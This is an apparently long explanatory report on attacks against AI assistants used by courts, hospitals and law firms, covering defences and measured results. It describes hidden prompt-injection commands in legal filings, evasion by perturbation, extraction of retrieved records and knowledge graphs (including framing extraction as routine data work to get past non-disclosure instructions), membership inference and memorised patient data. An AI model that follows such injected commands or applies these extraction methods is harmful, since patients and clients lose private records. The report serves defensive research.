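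The plaintiff told the court that he was auditing its AI systems. In an email to Koebler, he argued that his text could do no harm because either no AI would read it, or one would and the audit would succeed. But a clerk or the opposing lawyers could also have used a tool that obeyed the text without anyone noticing. Spader did not believe the explanation, particularly as the plaintiff had continued after a warning. He withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, which he considered the narrowest measure that would reliably stop the conduct. The plaintiff can still pursue his case and use AI to help write his filings.

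The Brazilian judge also accepted that the attempt had caused no concrete harm to the proceedings. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that he meant the fine as a deterrent, and that he spared the client because drafting a petition is the lawyer's responsibility. The fine was 10% of the claim, about 84,200 reais (roughly $16,000). The law allowed up to 20%, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem em*. The state bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days.

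Spader used Google's Gemini to translate this ruling, which he cited in his own decision, and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. The Connecticut court was therefore protected only because its staff did not run AI on the parties' filings.

Brazilian courts have since dealt with several more attempts. In Bahia, an appeal contained a hidden command to grant all its requests. Galileu flagged part of the command, and staff found the rest by pasting the appeal's text into Word. A majority of the regional labour court, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, fined only the lawyer. The court decided the appeal on its merits and awarded the client overtime pay. In September 2026, two Supreme Court judges voted to fine a lawyer even though one of them, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI for his votes (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em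 primeiro caso de prompt*).

Such penalties offer little protection against the attack PromptArmor imagined on Vincent AI, in which a lawyer downloads a document that an anonymous author posted online.

### Small changes that contain no instruction

An attacker can also change a system's answer without addressing the model. This form of evasion is best understood in programs that give a score, such as one that estimates whether a scan shows cancer. Suppose the program multiplies each pixel *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds the results:

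*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A positive score means cancer. The attacker may change each pixel by at most *ε*. To lower the score as far as possible, they darken every pixel that has a positive weight and brighten every pixel that has a negative one. The score then falls by

*ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

A program might score a scan for cancer by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding the results, with a positive score meaning cancer. If the scan has a million pixels and the weights average 0.0005 in size, ignoring sign, an attacker can shift each pixel by 0.004 in whichever direction lowers the score. This lowers the total by 0.004 × 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 2, so a scan that scored +1 would now score −1, and the program would report no cancer. No one would see the difference, because each pixel changes by only about one of the 256 shades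 in an ordinary image file.

For very small changes to the input, a real image model behaves approximately like a weighted sum of pixel values. A white-box attacker can calculate how strongly each pixel affects the score and use those values in place of the weights. A black-box attacker has to estimate them from many queries or from a similar model. Hiding an instruction requires much less knowledge of the model, since the attacker only has to write a sentence that many models might follow.

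Attacks on text replace words with near-synonyms, because a word can't be changed by a small fraction the way a number can. Suppose a program predicts from a statement of facts whether an employee will win a claim, and has learned from past judgments that "dismissed" tends to appear in successful claims. An employer's lawyer could write instead that the company "let the employee go". The facts are the same, but the predicted chance of success might fall. With access to the program, the lawyer could test which words affect the prediction most and keep the replacements that lower it furthest.

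This would be very hard to punish as an attack, because choosing favourable words is part of a lawyer's job. A patient can also describe the same pain as "unbearable" or "quite bad" without intending to mislead. Inventing a symptom, as the attacks on graph reasoners do, goes further because it changes the facts.

Neither the medical-advice trial nor the oncology study tested changes of this kind, though the trial paper warns that different wording could get past keyword-based safety filters. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text would not help either, because the attacker hides nothing.

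### Comparing the visible page with the extracted text

Hidden instructions are easier to detect because the file contains text that the page does not show. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça recommends that court systems keep the size, colour, contrast, position and layer of all the text they extract. Software can then send only normally visible text to the model and set the rest aside. It should also record what it removed and why, because the hidden text may be evidence of misconduct. The council prefers that a separate system do this before the AI application receives the document.

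The best field figures come from Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), a high court for non-constitutional matters. Its software scanned almost 6 million filings and flagged 116, and people confirmed hidden commands in 40 of those, according to *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026). That is about one confirmed case per 150,000 filings, and about a third of the alerts. Even if the other 76 were all false alarms, the court's staff had few filings to check. A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1% of filings would have produced about 6,000 false alarms.

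These figures don't show how many hidden commands the scan missed or how well the court's AI resists such commands. The STJ's president said in May that its system, STJ Logos, was built to block them, according to Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026), but that is the court's own assessment.

A simpler method is to turn each page into an image and have software read the text from it, which leaves out anything invisible. But this introduces reading errors and does not remove faint text. In the oncology study, GPT-4o followed instructions in dark grey on black about as often as clearly visible ones. An instruction in ordinary type in the middle of a 300-page exhibit would pass either check.

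### Separating data from instructions

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça also advises courts to mark the contents of a case file as untrusted data. This can help the model ignore commands inside the file, but does not guarantee that it will.

Clusmann and colleagues tested two defences, separately and together, on 54 attacked cases per model. One added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to follow the highest ethical standards. The other had a second copy of the model check the image for malicious content and confirm or correct the first answer. The ethical reminder lowered the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%. None of the defences worked on Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

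A rate of 27.8% is still far too high for cancer diagnosis. The second copy's failure also bears on the medical-advice trial's recommendation to have several models verify an answer, because a second copy of the same model is likely to follow the same instruction. A different model that never sees the suspect document might do better, but neither study tested that.

### Limiting what the output can trigger

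The remaining defence is to limit the damage from instructions that get through. In Vincent AI, displaying the answer as plain text instead of running it as code would have stopped the fake login page, even though the model had repeated everything the attacker wrote. Similarly, if a hospital assistant can draft a prescription but only a doctor can submit one, a hidden command cannot order a drug by itself.

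Conselho Nacional de Justiça suggests two further restrictions. A tool that summarises cases should fill in fixed fields, such as the facts, the requests and the disputed points, with a page reference for each. A filter should also stop the tool from producing phrases that belong in a judgment, such as a statement that the court grants a request. Such filters suit content that can be defined in advance, including passwords and confidential identifiers.

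These defences are much weaker against a slanted answer. The council points out that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has distorted it. The summary might leave out one damaging letter and still fill in every field with accurate references. Banning uploads from unverified internet sources, as PromptArmor advises, would prevent some of these attacks, but not those hidden in documents that an opponent discloses.

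## Extracting records from document stores and model weights

An attacker who can only ask a system questions may recover passages from the corpus, or learn that a particular person's record is in it (membership inference). They may also recover training records memorised in the model's weights, or build a working copy of the model.

### Getting a system to repeat its passages

To extract passages from a RAG system, the attacker writes a query with two parts. One part resembles the text they want, so that the retriever adds it to the prompt. The other part is an instruction to reproduce the retrieved text. If a hospital chatbot searches past consultations, a question about warfarin might bring two patients' consultations into the prompt, and a model that followed the instruction would copy them into its answer. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the database, because the chatbot retrieves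 the records.

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this two-part query on a corpus of 200,000 dialogues between doctors and patients. They sent 250 queries about particular diseases to a system that retrieved two dialogues at a time. They recovered 89 relevant dialogues when the system used Llama-2-7B, 41 with Llama-2-13B and 148 with GPT-3.5-turbo. The queries retrieved the same 445 dialogues each time, so the results differed because some models repeated the retrieved dialogues more often than others.

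Those models date from 2023, and newer ones resist the simple version of the attack better. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared five such attacks with its own, SECRET, on 1,000 randomly chosen medical dialogues. (This is not the He who wrote the building-regulations thesis.) The system retrieved ten dialogues per query, so an attacker needed at least 100 queries to see them all. The table shows the share of the corpus the attacks recovered with about 300 queries, counting only near-verbatim copies. The protective instruction was not to disclose the retrieved text.

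| Model | Best of the five other attacks, protective instruction | SECRET, no instruction | SECRET, protective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.4% | 49.1% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 48.7% | 49.4% |

The instruction stopped most of the other attacks but made almost no difference to SECRET, which adapts its queries to the target model and to the dialogues already recovered. Without the corpus, the same models output none of the dialogues, so they came from retrieval, not training. These rates describe systems from early 2025, and all four models now have successors.

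The percentages would be much lower on a large corpus, because a system that retrieves ten passages per query can expose at most 3,000 in 300 queries, or 0.3% of a million clinical notes. The number of records recovered per query is more informative. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SECRET recovered 340 patient dialogues in about 300 queries, or just over one new dialogue per query.

Older attacks waste many of their queries on passages they have already retrieved. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, ran Zeng and colleagues' attack on a system built on Llama-2-7B, and its 250 queries leaked 650 passages, only 103 of them distinct. ALDEN estimates which topics the corpus covers and steers each new query towards those it has rarely queried. It recovered 574 distinct passages with the same number of queries. According to *SNAPRAG* (2026), adaptive attacks that use a language model to write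 their queries often need a large and unpredictable number of queries. This gives a hospital a reason to limit queries per user.

### Learning that a record is in the corpus

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document, or knows much of what it says, and wants to find out whether the corpus contains it. The attack relies on the system answering questions about the document better when it can retrieve it. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) lists several ways to measure this. An attacker can ask the system directly whether it has the document, compare the wording of an answer with the document, remove words from the document and count how many the system restores, or ask questions that only someone with the document could answer.

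*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack of the last kind, which asks 30 natural-sounding questions about each document. A simple score for such an attack is

score = (number of answers that match the document) / (number of questions)

If the system answers 27 of 30 questions about a discharge letter correctly, the score is 0.9. A system without the letter might guess six correctly, for a score of 0.2. The attacker chooses a threshold between those scores and treats anything above it as a sign that the letter is in the corpus.

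On three collections of scientific and medical literature, ranging from 3,500 to 116,000 documents, the attack almost perfectly separated documents in the corpus from those outside it. Patient records might be harder to separate, because notes on different patients often share the same template text. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) presents a later attack that needs only five queries.

An attacker who already has a document can still learn something from its presence in a corpus. If an employer has a doctor's letter that says only that an employee is unfit for work, and finds that the letter is in an addiction clinic's corpus, the employer learns that the employee is being treated for addiction. A company might ask a law firm's assistant about a letter the company sent to a former employee. Detailed answers would suggest that the employee has hired the firm, perhaps before making any claim.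 Each attacker would need to be able to query the clinic's or firm's assistant.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, propose a defence that detects when a query resembles one document far more than any other, as membership inference queries usually do, and hides that document from the model. They report that it protects against several attacks while keeping the system useful. However, a doctor's question about one patient probably fits the same pattern, so the defence seems better suited to an assistant that searches literature than to one that searches records.

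### Records memorised in the weights

A model trained on patient records can leak them even if it has no corpus to retrieve from. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a training record and check whether it continues with the original text. Formally, a text *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if a *k*-token string *p* comes immediately before *s* in the training data and the model, given *p*, produces *s* when it always chooses the most probable next token. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies this definition to patient records, with *p* as a patient's earlier history and *s* as what happened next.

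A correct continuation doesn't prove that the model memorised the record. If the history describes type 2 diabetes, any good medical model might continue with metformin, the standard first drug. Auditors can separate memory from medical knowledge by planting random markers, known as canaries, in the training data. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes such an audit with 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database. The audit uses two matching models, one trained on records that each end with a randomly chosen marker, A or B. Medical knowledge can't predict the marker, so a model that favours the right one for a patient must have memorised something about that patient's record.

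Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. To test memorisation, they then gave the model the start of each record. The table shows how often the output repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

| Tokens of the record given to the model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
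|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 300 | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 500 | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The first column of results serves as a control, because the model had presumably never seen these records before fine-tuning. Its matches there probably came from standard phrases and from text that the record repeats. Fine-tuning accounts for the additional matches. It also raised the share of patients for whom the model's first suggested diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%. With a medical version of Llama 3, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, but accuracy didn't peak until the seventh, so stopping training early would reduce memorisation but also lose some accuracy.

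Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reproduced 3,192 items that count as protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This doesn't mean that it exposed 3,192 patients, because some of the names may belong to doctors and a date alone identifies nobody. The attacker in this test already had part of each record.

### When a recovered record identifies someone

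In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) studied what an attacker could learn about a patient without any of that patient's notes. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices in the United States. They gave the model increasing amounts of information about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

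They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the attacker knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
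| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Public facts were almost useless, but the details in an ordinary appointment reminder were enough to reveal some diagnoses. A relative, a member of the billing staff or anyone else who sees the reminder could have those details. With them, 95.9% of the generated notes contained text copied from the patient's real notes, taken from nearly three different notes on average.

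Ronaghi and colleagues also ran the test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. When the test included appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.22 higher for the patients in the training data, and 0.32 higher for HIV. The model's output therefore reflected what it had learned about these individuals, not only what their age and sex would predict.

The copied text was less revealing than its quantity suggests. About 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as a list of symptoms that the patient didn't have, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. A leak identifies someone only if it contains a fact specific to that patient and the attacker can connect it to them. In this test the attacker supplied the name, so that connection already existed.

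When the model disclosed an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but half the patients in that test had had one, compared with 7.8% of those in the training data. If the model made errors at the same rates across the training data, about 80% of its disclosures would be right. Ronaghi and colleagues chose a training group in which every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and they tested the model before the further training that turns it into a chat assistant. That training might suppress the copying or make the model easier to question.

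Adding retrieval can reduce leaks of training data from a model's weights. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, a small open model, the beginnings of 1,000 emails from its training data. It reconstructed 213 of them without retrieval and 34 when the system also retrieved medical dialogues. Retrieval may just shift the risk from the training data to the retrieval corpus, because a model that relies on retrieved text can repeat that text instead.

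### Copying the model

An attacker can copy a model by training another model on its answers. If the model generates reports from X-rays, the attacker submits many images, saves the reports and fine-tunes an open multimodal model (one that handles both images and text) on the image-report pairs.

The copy's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right, and its fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the original. If the original and the copy each correctly judge whether pneumonia is present in 90 of 100 images but make their mistakes on different images, the copy's accuracy is 90% and its fidelity is 80%. Accuracy is what matters to a company that wants a free product, but an attacker who wants to practise evasion needs fidelity, because an altered scan that fools the copy must also fool the original.

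Goh and colleagues warn that querying alone can partly reconstruct a hospital's proprietary model, but they don't say how many queries a medical copy would take or how accurate it would be. The number of queries needed determines whether limiting them would help. If each account were limited to 100 images a day, an attacker would need 500 days to collect 50,000 reports with one account, but only five days with 100 accounts. A limit therefore works much better if each account belongs to a verified person.

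### Access rights before retrieval

The strongest protection for a corpus is to search only the documents that the user may read. If *D* is the corpus and *u* the user, the retriever ranks only

*D*ᵤ = {*d* ∈ *D* : *u* may read *d*}

A passage outside *D*ᵤ never enters the prompt, so no wording of the question can make the model repeat it. This protection relies on ordinary database permissions rather than the model's judgement, which SECRET overcame. The argument for it is based on this design, not on measured attack rates.

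Checking a user's permissions before searching the corpus avoids two problems. Suppose a law firm's system instead finds the five best passages in the whole corpus and then deletes those the lawyer isn't allowed to read. If it deletes four, the lawyer gets a poor answer and may also guess that a colleague has a file on the same subject.

Goh and colleagues recommend verifying each user's identity before a prompt reaches the model and separating stored conversations by user. They cite an experiment in which instructions hidden in web pages made a system reveal earlier conversations. A patient's chatbot should therefore have access only to that patient's record and previous questions.

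Access rights don't stop a dishonest employee, or a thief with the employee's password, from extracting records the employee is allowed to read. They also can't protect training data. Once a law firm fine-tunes one model on every client's files, every lawyer who uses it is using weights shaped by all of those files.

### Separate stores for patients and legal matters

An organisation can keep a separate index for each patient or legal matter, so that a mistake in one permission setting exposes one file instead of the whole collection. A firm that fine-tunes a model could likewise train a separate adapter for each client and load it only for that client's lawyers.

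Separation makes some useful searches impossible. A lawyer could no longer ask how the firm had handled a similar clause for other clients, and a doctor could not look for earlier patients with the same rare reaction. Organisations that need such searches could keep a second collection of records with the identifying details removed.

### Protecting the vector index

The index of embeddings needs the same permissions, encryption and deletion rules as the documents. Because embeddings preserve much of a text's meaning, an attacker who steals the index can run many other texts through the same embedding model, train a second model to turn those embeddings back into text, and then apply it to the stolen embeddings. The recovered text may be only partial, especially for long passages, but a drug, a diagnosis and a name would be enough to harm a patient.

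Without reconstructing any text, the thief can embed a sentence such as "this patient has HIV" and look for the closest entries in the index. If the index stores patient numbers with the embeddings, the matches could identify people. A hospital that deletes a patient's record must therefore delete the record's embeddings too. Guan, Kwok and colleagues (2025) review 23 articles on medical RAG in *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots*. They treat storage as a separate point of risk and conclude that developers don't protect patient data consistently.

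### Removing identifying details

De-identification removes names, dates and other identifiers before text enters a corpus or training set. It limits the harm from leaks that get past the access rules, but it is less useful for an assistant that has to answer questions about a named patient.

Li and colleagues reviewed 200 outputs that overlapped with the training records and found 30 identifiers that an automatic tool had missed. The count overstates the tool's failure, because 23 of the 30 gave only the patient's sex, which HIPAA's standard list does not require hospitals to remove. More seriously, the outputs contained 98 other sensitive details, including histories of substance use, family events and treatments. A combination of such details can identify someone without a name. Legal files are probably even harder to de-identify, because the facts of a dispute may point to only one company.

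### Filtering questions and answers

Filters try to recognise an extraction attempt or remove private text from the answer. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested six attacks against four defences on medical dialogues and three other collections. One defence, which used a language model to reject suspicious queries, blocked most attacks that openly asked for a copy of the retrieved text. It did not block IKEA, which asks ordinary-sounding questions and pieces together the answers. An instruction to withhold sensitive content also did little against IKEA. However, an attacker using IKEA gets paraphrases and less of the original text.

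A third defence discards passages whose similarity to the query falls below a threshold. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.3 hindered attacks that used unnatural queries but had much less effect on IKEA and another attack with natural wording. A threshold of 0.5 or more stopped almost all extraction, but it also removed many passages that legitimate users needed.

The fourth defence has the model summarise the passages instead of quoting them. Zeng and colleagues found that summarising roughly halved the leakage when the attacker wanted any text at all. It helped much less when the attacker wanted a particular kind of information, and with a corpus of emails it increased the number of personal details in the answers. A summary of a patient's notes is supposed to keep the diagnosis, which may be what the attacker wants.

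### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model. It is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee, but it protects the training data and not the passages that a system retrieves. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ only in one patient's data, and let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

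Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger privacy, because the model must turn out almost the same with or without the patient's data. The term *δ* (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the limit set by *ε* fails.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that Mrs Patel's record was in the training data. Ignoring *δ*, studying the model can multiply these odds by at most *e*^*ε*.

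| *ε* | Largest increase in the odds | Highest possible belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.7% |

These are limits, and a real attack may achieve much less. At *ε* = 8, however, the guarantee alone offers Mrs Patel little reassurance.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether it covers one note or one patient. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' training data had about 14 notes each. If the guarantee is *ε* = 0.5 for each note, it weakens to *ε* = 7 for a patient with 14 notes, and the largest increase in the odds rises from 1.6 times to about 1,100 times.

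Developers usually apply differential privacy by limiting how far any one example can move the weights in a training step, then adding random noise to the step. The noise reduces the quality of the answers, particularly on rare subjects, as a simple count illustrates. A hospital can add noise with an average size of 1/*ε* to the number of patients who bled after taking two drugs together, then publish the result. At *ε* = 0.1, the published number is wrong by 10 on average, which hardly matters if 3,000 patients bled but hides the danger if only three did.

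The accuracy that a clinical language model loses to differential privacy depends on *ε*, the amount of data and the task. Fine-tuning without differential privacy improved the diagnoses of Li and colleagues' model by about six percentage points. This suggests that if the noise reduced accuracy by more than that, the hospital would do better to use the original model than to fine-tune it on patient records.

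## Reconstructing a private knowledge graph by asking questions

A knowledge graph is easier for an attacker to explore than a document store, because each answer may supply new names to ask about. If an assistant answers that Dr Shah treats Mrs Patel and Mr Jones, the attacker can ask about both patients next. A text passage about one patient seldom indicates which question would retrieve a passage about another. A company that copies the triples of a rival's drug-discovery graph can also load them straight into its own database, whereas it would first have to extract the facts from copied passages.

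### What a graph adds to the leakage

Liu and colleagues compared ordinary RAG, LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG. They built each system once from 5,000 doctor-patient dialogues and once from 5,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Their black-box attacker sent 250 queries per attack. Targeted queries named a disease or asked for something specific, such as a phone number. Untargeted queries began with a random phrase from the web, which made the retriever return arbitrary parts of the graph. Both kinds of query then asked for the retrieved entities and relations.

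The table shows how much of the retrieved material appeared in the answers about the medical dialogues. The ranges cover DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

| Attack and type of content | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, entities | 22.9–23.9% | 39.8–68.6% | 26.1–40.6% |
| Targeted, relations | 12.6–14.4% | 34.1–72.3% | 28.4–33.5% |
| Untargeted, entities | 6.5–9.5% | 20.9–72.8% | 25.2–30.8% |
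| Untargeted, relations | 0.1–0.9% | 13.8–68.3% | 18.1–22.8% |

These are shares of what the retriever returned for each query, not of the whole graph, but the leaks add up over many queries. On the medical graph of 12,283 entities, 50 targeted queries exposed about 5% of the entities and 250 exposed over 27%, or roughly 13 new entities per query.

Liu and colleagues' results support their conclusion that a graph leaks more structured information than ordinary RAG, but not their conclusion that it leaks less of the original text. Ordinary RAG copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from a source document in 4 of 3,000 answers, and the graph-based systems did so in 21 of 6,000. Both rates are tiny, but the graph-based rate is higher. The attack prompted every system for entities and relations, so it was a poor test of how much text ordinary RAG would copy. The attacks on document stores described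 in the previous section show that it can copy a great deal.

Counting only source text also understates what a graph reveals. The graph-based systems repeated thousands of excerpts from descriptions the indexing model had written, and these can contain the same private facts. One description of a relation gave an Enron employee's mobile number, which the indexing model had taken from his email signature.

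The graph made the most difference to details of this kind. On the emails, targeted attacks extracted 46 to 53 personal details from ordinary RAG and 542 to 727 from GraphRAG. On the medical dialogues, they extracted about 200 from each of the three systems. The medical counts are doubtful because an extraction was supposed to count only if the answer copied 20 consecutive tokens, yet the study reports 207 extractions from ordinary RAG and no copied passages of that length.

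### Following relations from one patient to the next

Liu and colleagues chose their queries without regard to how the graph's entities were connected. Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *GraphSteal*, use each answer to choose the next question. A small patient graph with six entities and six relations shows how this works:

- (Dr Shah, treats, Mrs Patel)
- (Dr Shah, treats, Mr Jones)
- (Mrs Patel, takes, warfarin)
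- (Mrs Patel, has, atrial fibrillation), an irregular heartbeat
- (Mr Jones, has, HIV)
- (warfarin, prescribed for, atrial fibrillation)

To copy the whole graph, the attacker uses a breadth-first search, which finishes with all the neighbours of one entity before moving further out. If *F*ₜ is the set of entities to ask about in round *t*, and *N*(*v*) is the set of neighbours that the answer about entity *v* reveals, then

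*F*ₜ₊₁ = (the union of *N*(*v*) for all *v* in *F*ₜ) minus the entities already found

Starting from Dr Shah, the search goes as follows.

| Query | Entity asked about | New relations | Total recovered | Entities still to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr Shah | 2 | 2 | Mrs Patel, Mr Jones |
| 2 | Mrs Patel | 2 | 4 | Mr Jones, warfarin, atrial fibrillation |
| 3 | Mr Jones | 1 | 5 | warfarin, atrial fibrillation, HIV |
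| 4 | warfarin | 1 | 6 | atrial fibrillation, HIV |
| 5 | atrial fibrillation | 0 | 6 | HIV |
| 6 | HIV | 0 | 6 | none |

The attacker has every relation after four queries but needs two more to find out that nothing is missing.

A depth-first search follows a single path towards a chosen target. An attacker interested in Mr Jones asks about Dr Shah and then about Mr Jones. These two queries reveal his HIV diagnosis and recover three of the six relations. An attacker who already knows the patient's name could start with it, so the path matters most when the attacker knows only the patient's circumstances. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the attacker starts with patients who had heart bypass surgery, picks one, and confirms that this patient later developed atrial fibrillation. Two more queries reveal the treatment and the dates and doses of each drug.

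Gu and colleagues tested both searches on hospital records from MIMIC-IV. They also tested the breadth-first search on Freebase, a general-knowledge graph. They attacked LightRAG and Think-on-Graph, a system in which a language model explores the graph step by step. Each system ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B. The breadth-first search recovered 91% to 96% of the entities in the medical graphs and 89% to 93% in the general ones. The depth-first search had F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.92 on the medical graphs.

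The paper bases its claim to recover over 90% of a graph on these results, but the team tested pieces cut from the full databases, and each medical piece centred on one patient. In a separate test by size, the attack recovered 92% of the entities in medical graphs of 100 to 500 entities but only 64% in those with more than 5,000. The headline rates therefore seem to describe small graphs. Recovery also fell when entities had many connections, because a long list of neighbours may not fit in the prompt. Errors in early answers also misdirected later queries.

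Microsoft's GraphRAG gave up about 71% of the entities. Its community summaries leave out some individual relations, which offers a little protection.

The attack needed 105 to 116 queries for every 100 entities, or about one per entity, as in the example. Liu and colleagues' queries exposed far more entities each but openly asked for a list, whereas many of GraphSteal's queries resemble a doctor's questions about a case.

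### Extraction from a system told not to disclose its graph

A hospital would probably instruct its assistant not to reveal the graph. *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on Microsoft's GraphRAG with such an instruction in place. The model was instructed to give only summaries of the retrieved data and never to disclose entities, relations or how they were connected.

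They first tried six earlier attacks, most of which openly ask the model to repeat what it has retrieved. With the instruction in place, GPT-4o mini refused at least 99.7% of the queries from five of them. It refused only 30% of the queries from the sixth, a plain request to repeat everything, but that attack recovered little with or without the instruction.

When the model did answer, it reworded the data. A relation recorded as "contraindicated with" might come back as "best avoided alongside", so the attacker could not tell how the graph stored the relation or, in some cases, its direction. Repeating a request mostly produced the same refusal or the same few facts.

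Song and colleagues' own attack, GRASP, avoids these problems by presenting extraction as a routine data-processing task. It adapts later queries to what earlier ones found, and it makes the model keep each retrieved record separate so that the model doesn't join the beginning of one relation to the end of another. In a test on the Enron emails, the share of reported relations that were real fell from 65% to 34% without the separation.

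The main test used 50 target entities from each of two graphs, one built from 5,000 medical dialogues and the other from 5,000 Enron emails. The attacker knew each target's name and had ten queries to recover all its direct relations. A recovered relation counted only if both entities, the type of relation and its direction were correct. Precision is the share of reported relations that were real, recall is the share of real relations that the attack recovered, and

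F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the medical results as percentages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 | 52.9 | 51.4 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.5 | 56.0 | 63.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 82.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.6 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 34.5 |

For one patient, GRASP recovered every relation, including a diagnosis of kidney stones, the doctor's name, the prescribed drugs and the scans. But with GPT-4o mini, half of what the attacker obtained about the targets was false, and the attacker would not be able to tell which half from the answers. F1 on the emails ranged from 65.6 to 82.9, so the medical graph was no easier to steal from than the emails.

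GPT-5 mini resisted the earlier attacks almost completely, but it followed this attack's detailed task more accurately than the older GPT-4o mini did, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. All four models tested date from 2024 or 2025 and have successors, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on those successors.

Every target had at least five relations, so the results may not hold for a patient with few relations in the graph. The retriever also limits any such attack. On the emails with GPT-4o mini, 30% of the targets' relations were not recovered by any attack, mostly because the retriever rarely put them in the prompt.

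Song and colleagues then tested the attack under harder conditions, using the emails and GPT-4o mini. With more than 50,000 documents in the system, F1 fell from 65.6 to 52.7. When the attacker didn't know any names, 29 exploratory queries produced 779 candidates, 700 of them real entities, and attacking those gave an F1 of 54.9. The attack became less accurate further from each target, with an F1 of 52.5 for relations two steps away and 33.8 for relations three steps away, so an accurate copy of a large graph is much harder to obtain than one person's profile.

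### Query limits and traversal detection

The next table shows how various defences affected GRASP on the emails with GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1 |
| Limits on query rate and repetition | 65.2 |
| General filter for harmful content | 65.2 |
| Language model that judges the user's intent | 51.8 |
| Classifier trained on earlier attacks | 48.2 |
| Amazon Bedrock's configurable filters | 47.1 |
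| Removal of retrieved records that poorly match the query | 42.9 |
| Masking of names, email addresses and usernames | 40.5 |
| Decoy columns, with the protective instruction | 14.5 |

Rate limits barely affected GRASP because it needs so few queries. In another test, three queries were enough for an F1 of 63.2. The attacker can also spread its queries out and put ordinary questions between them.

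A rate limit is more useful against theft of the whole graph. At GraphSteal's rate, copying Song and colleagues' medical graph of 16,370 entities would take about 18,000 queries, or 180 days for one account limited to 100 a day. Gu and colleagues argue that their attack would largely escape rate limits. That is plausible for the 110 or so queries that recover 100 entities, but not for 18,000. But if each answer can list a dozen new entities, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, copying the graph under the same limit would take much less time.

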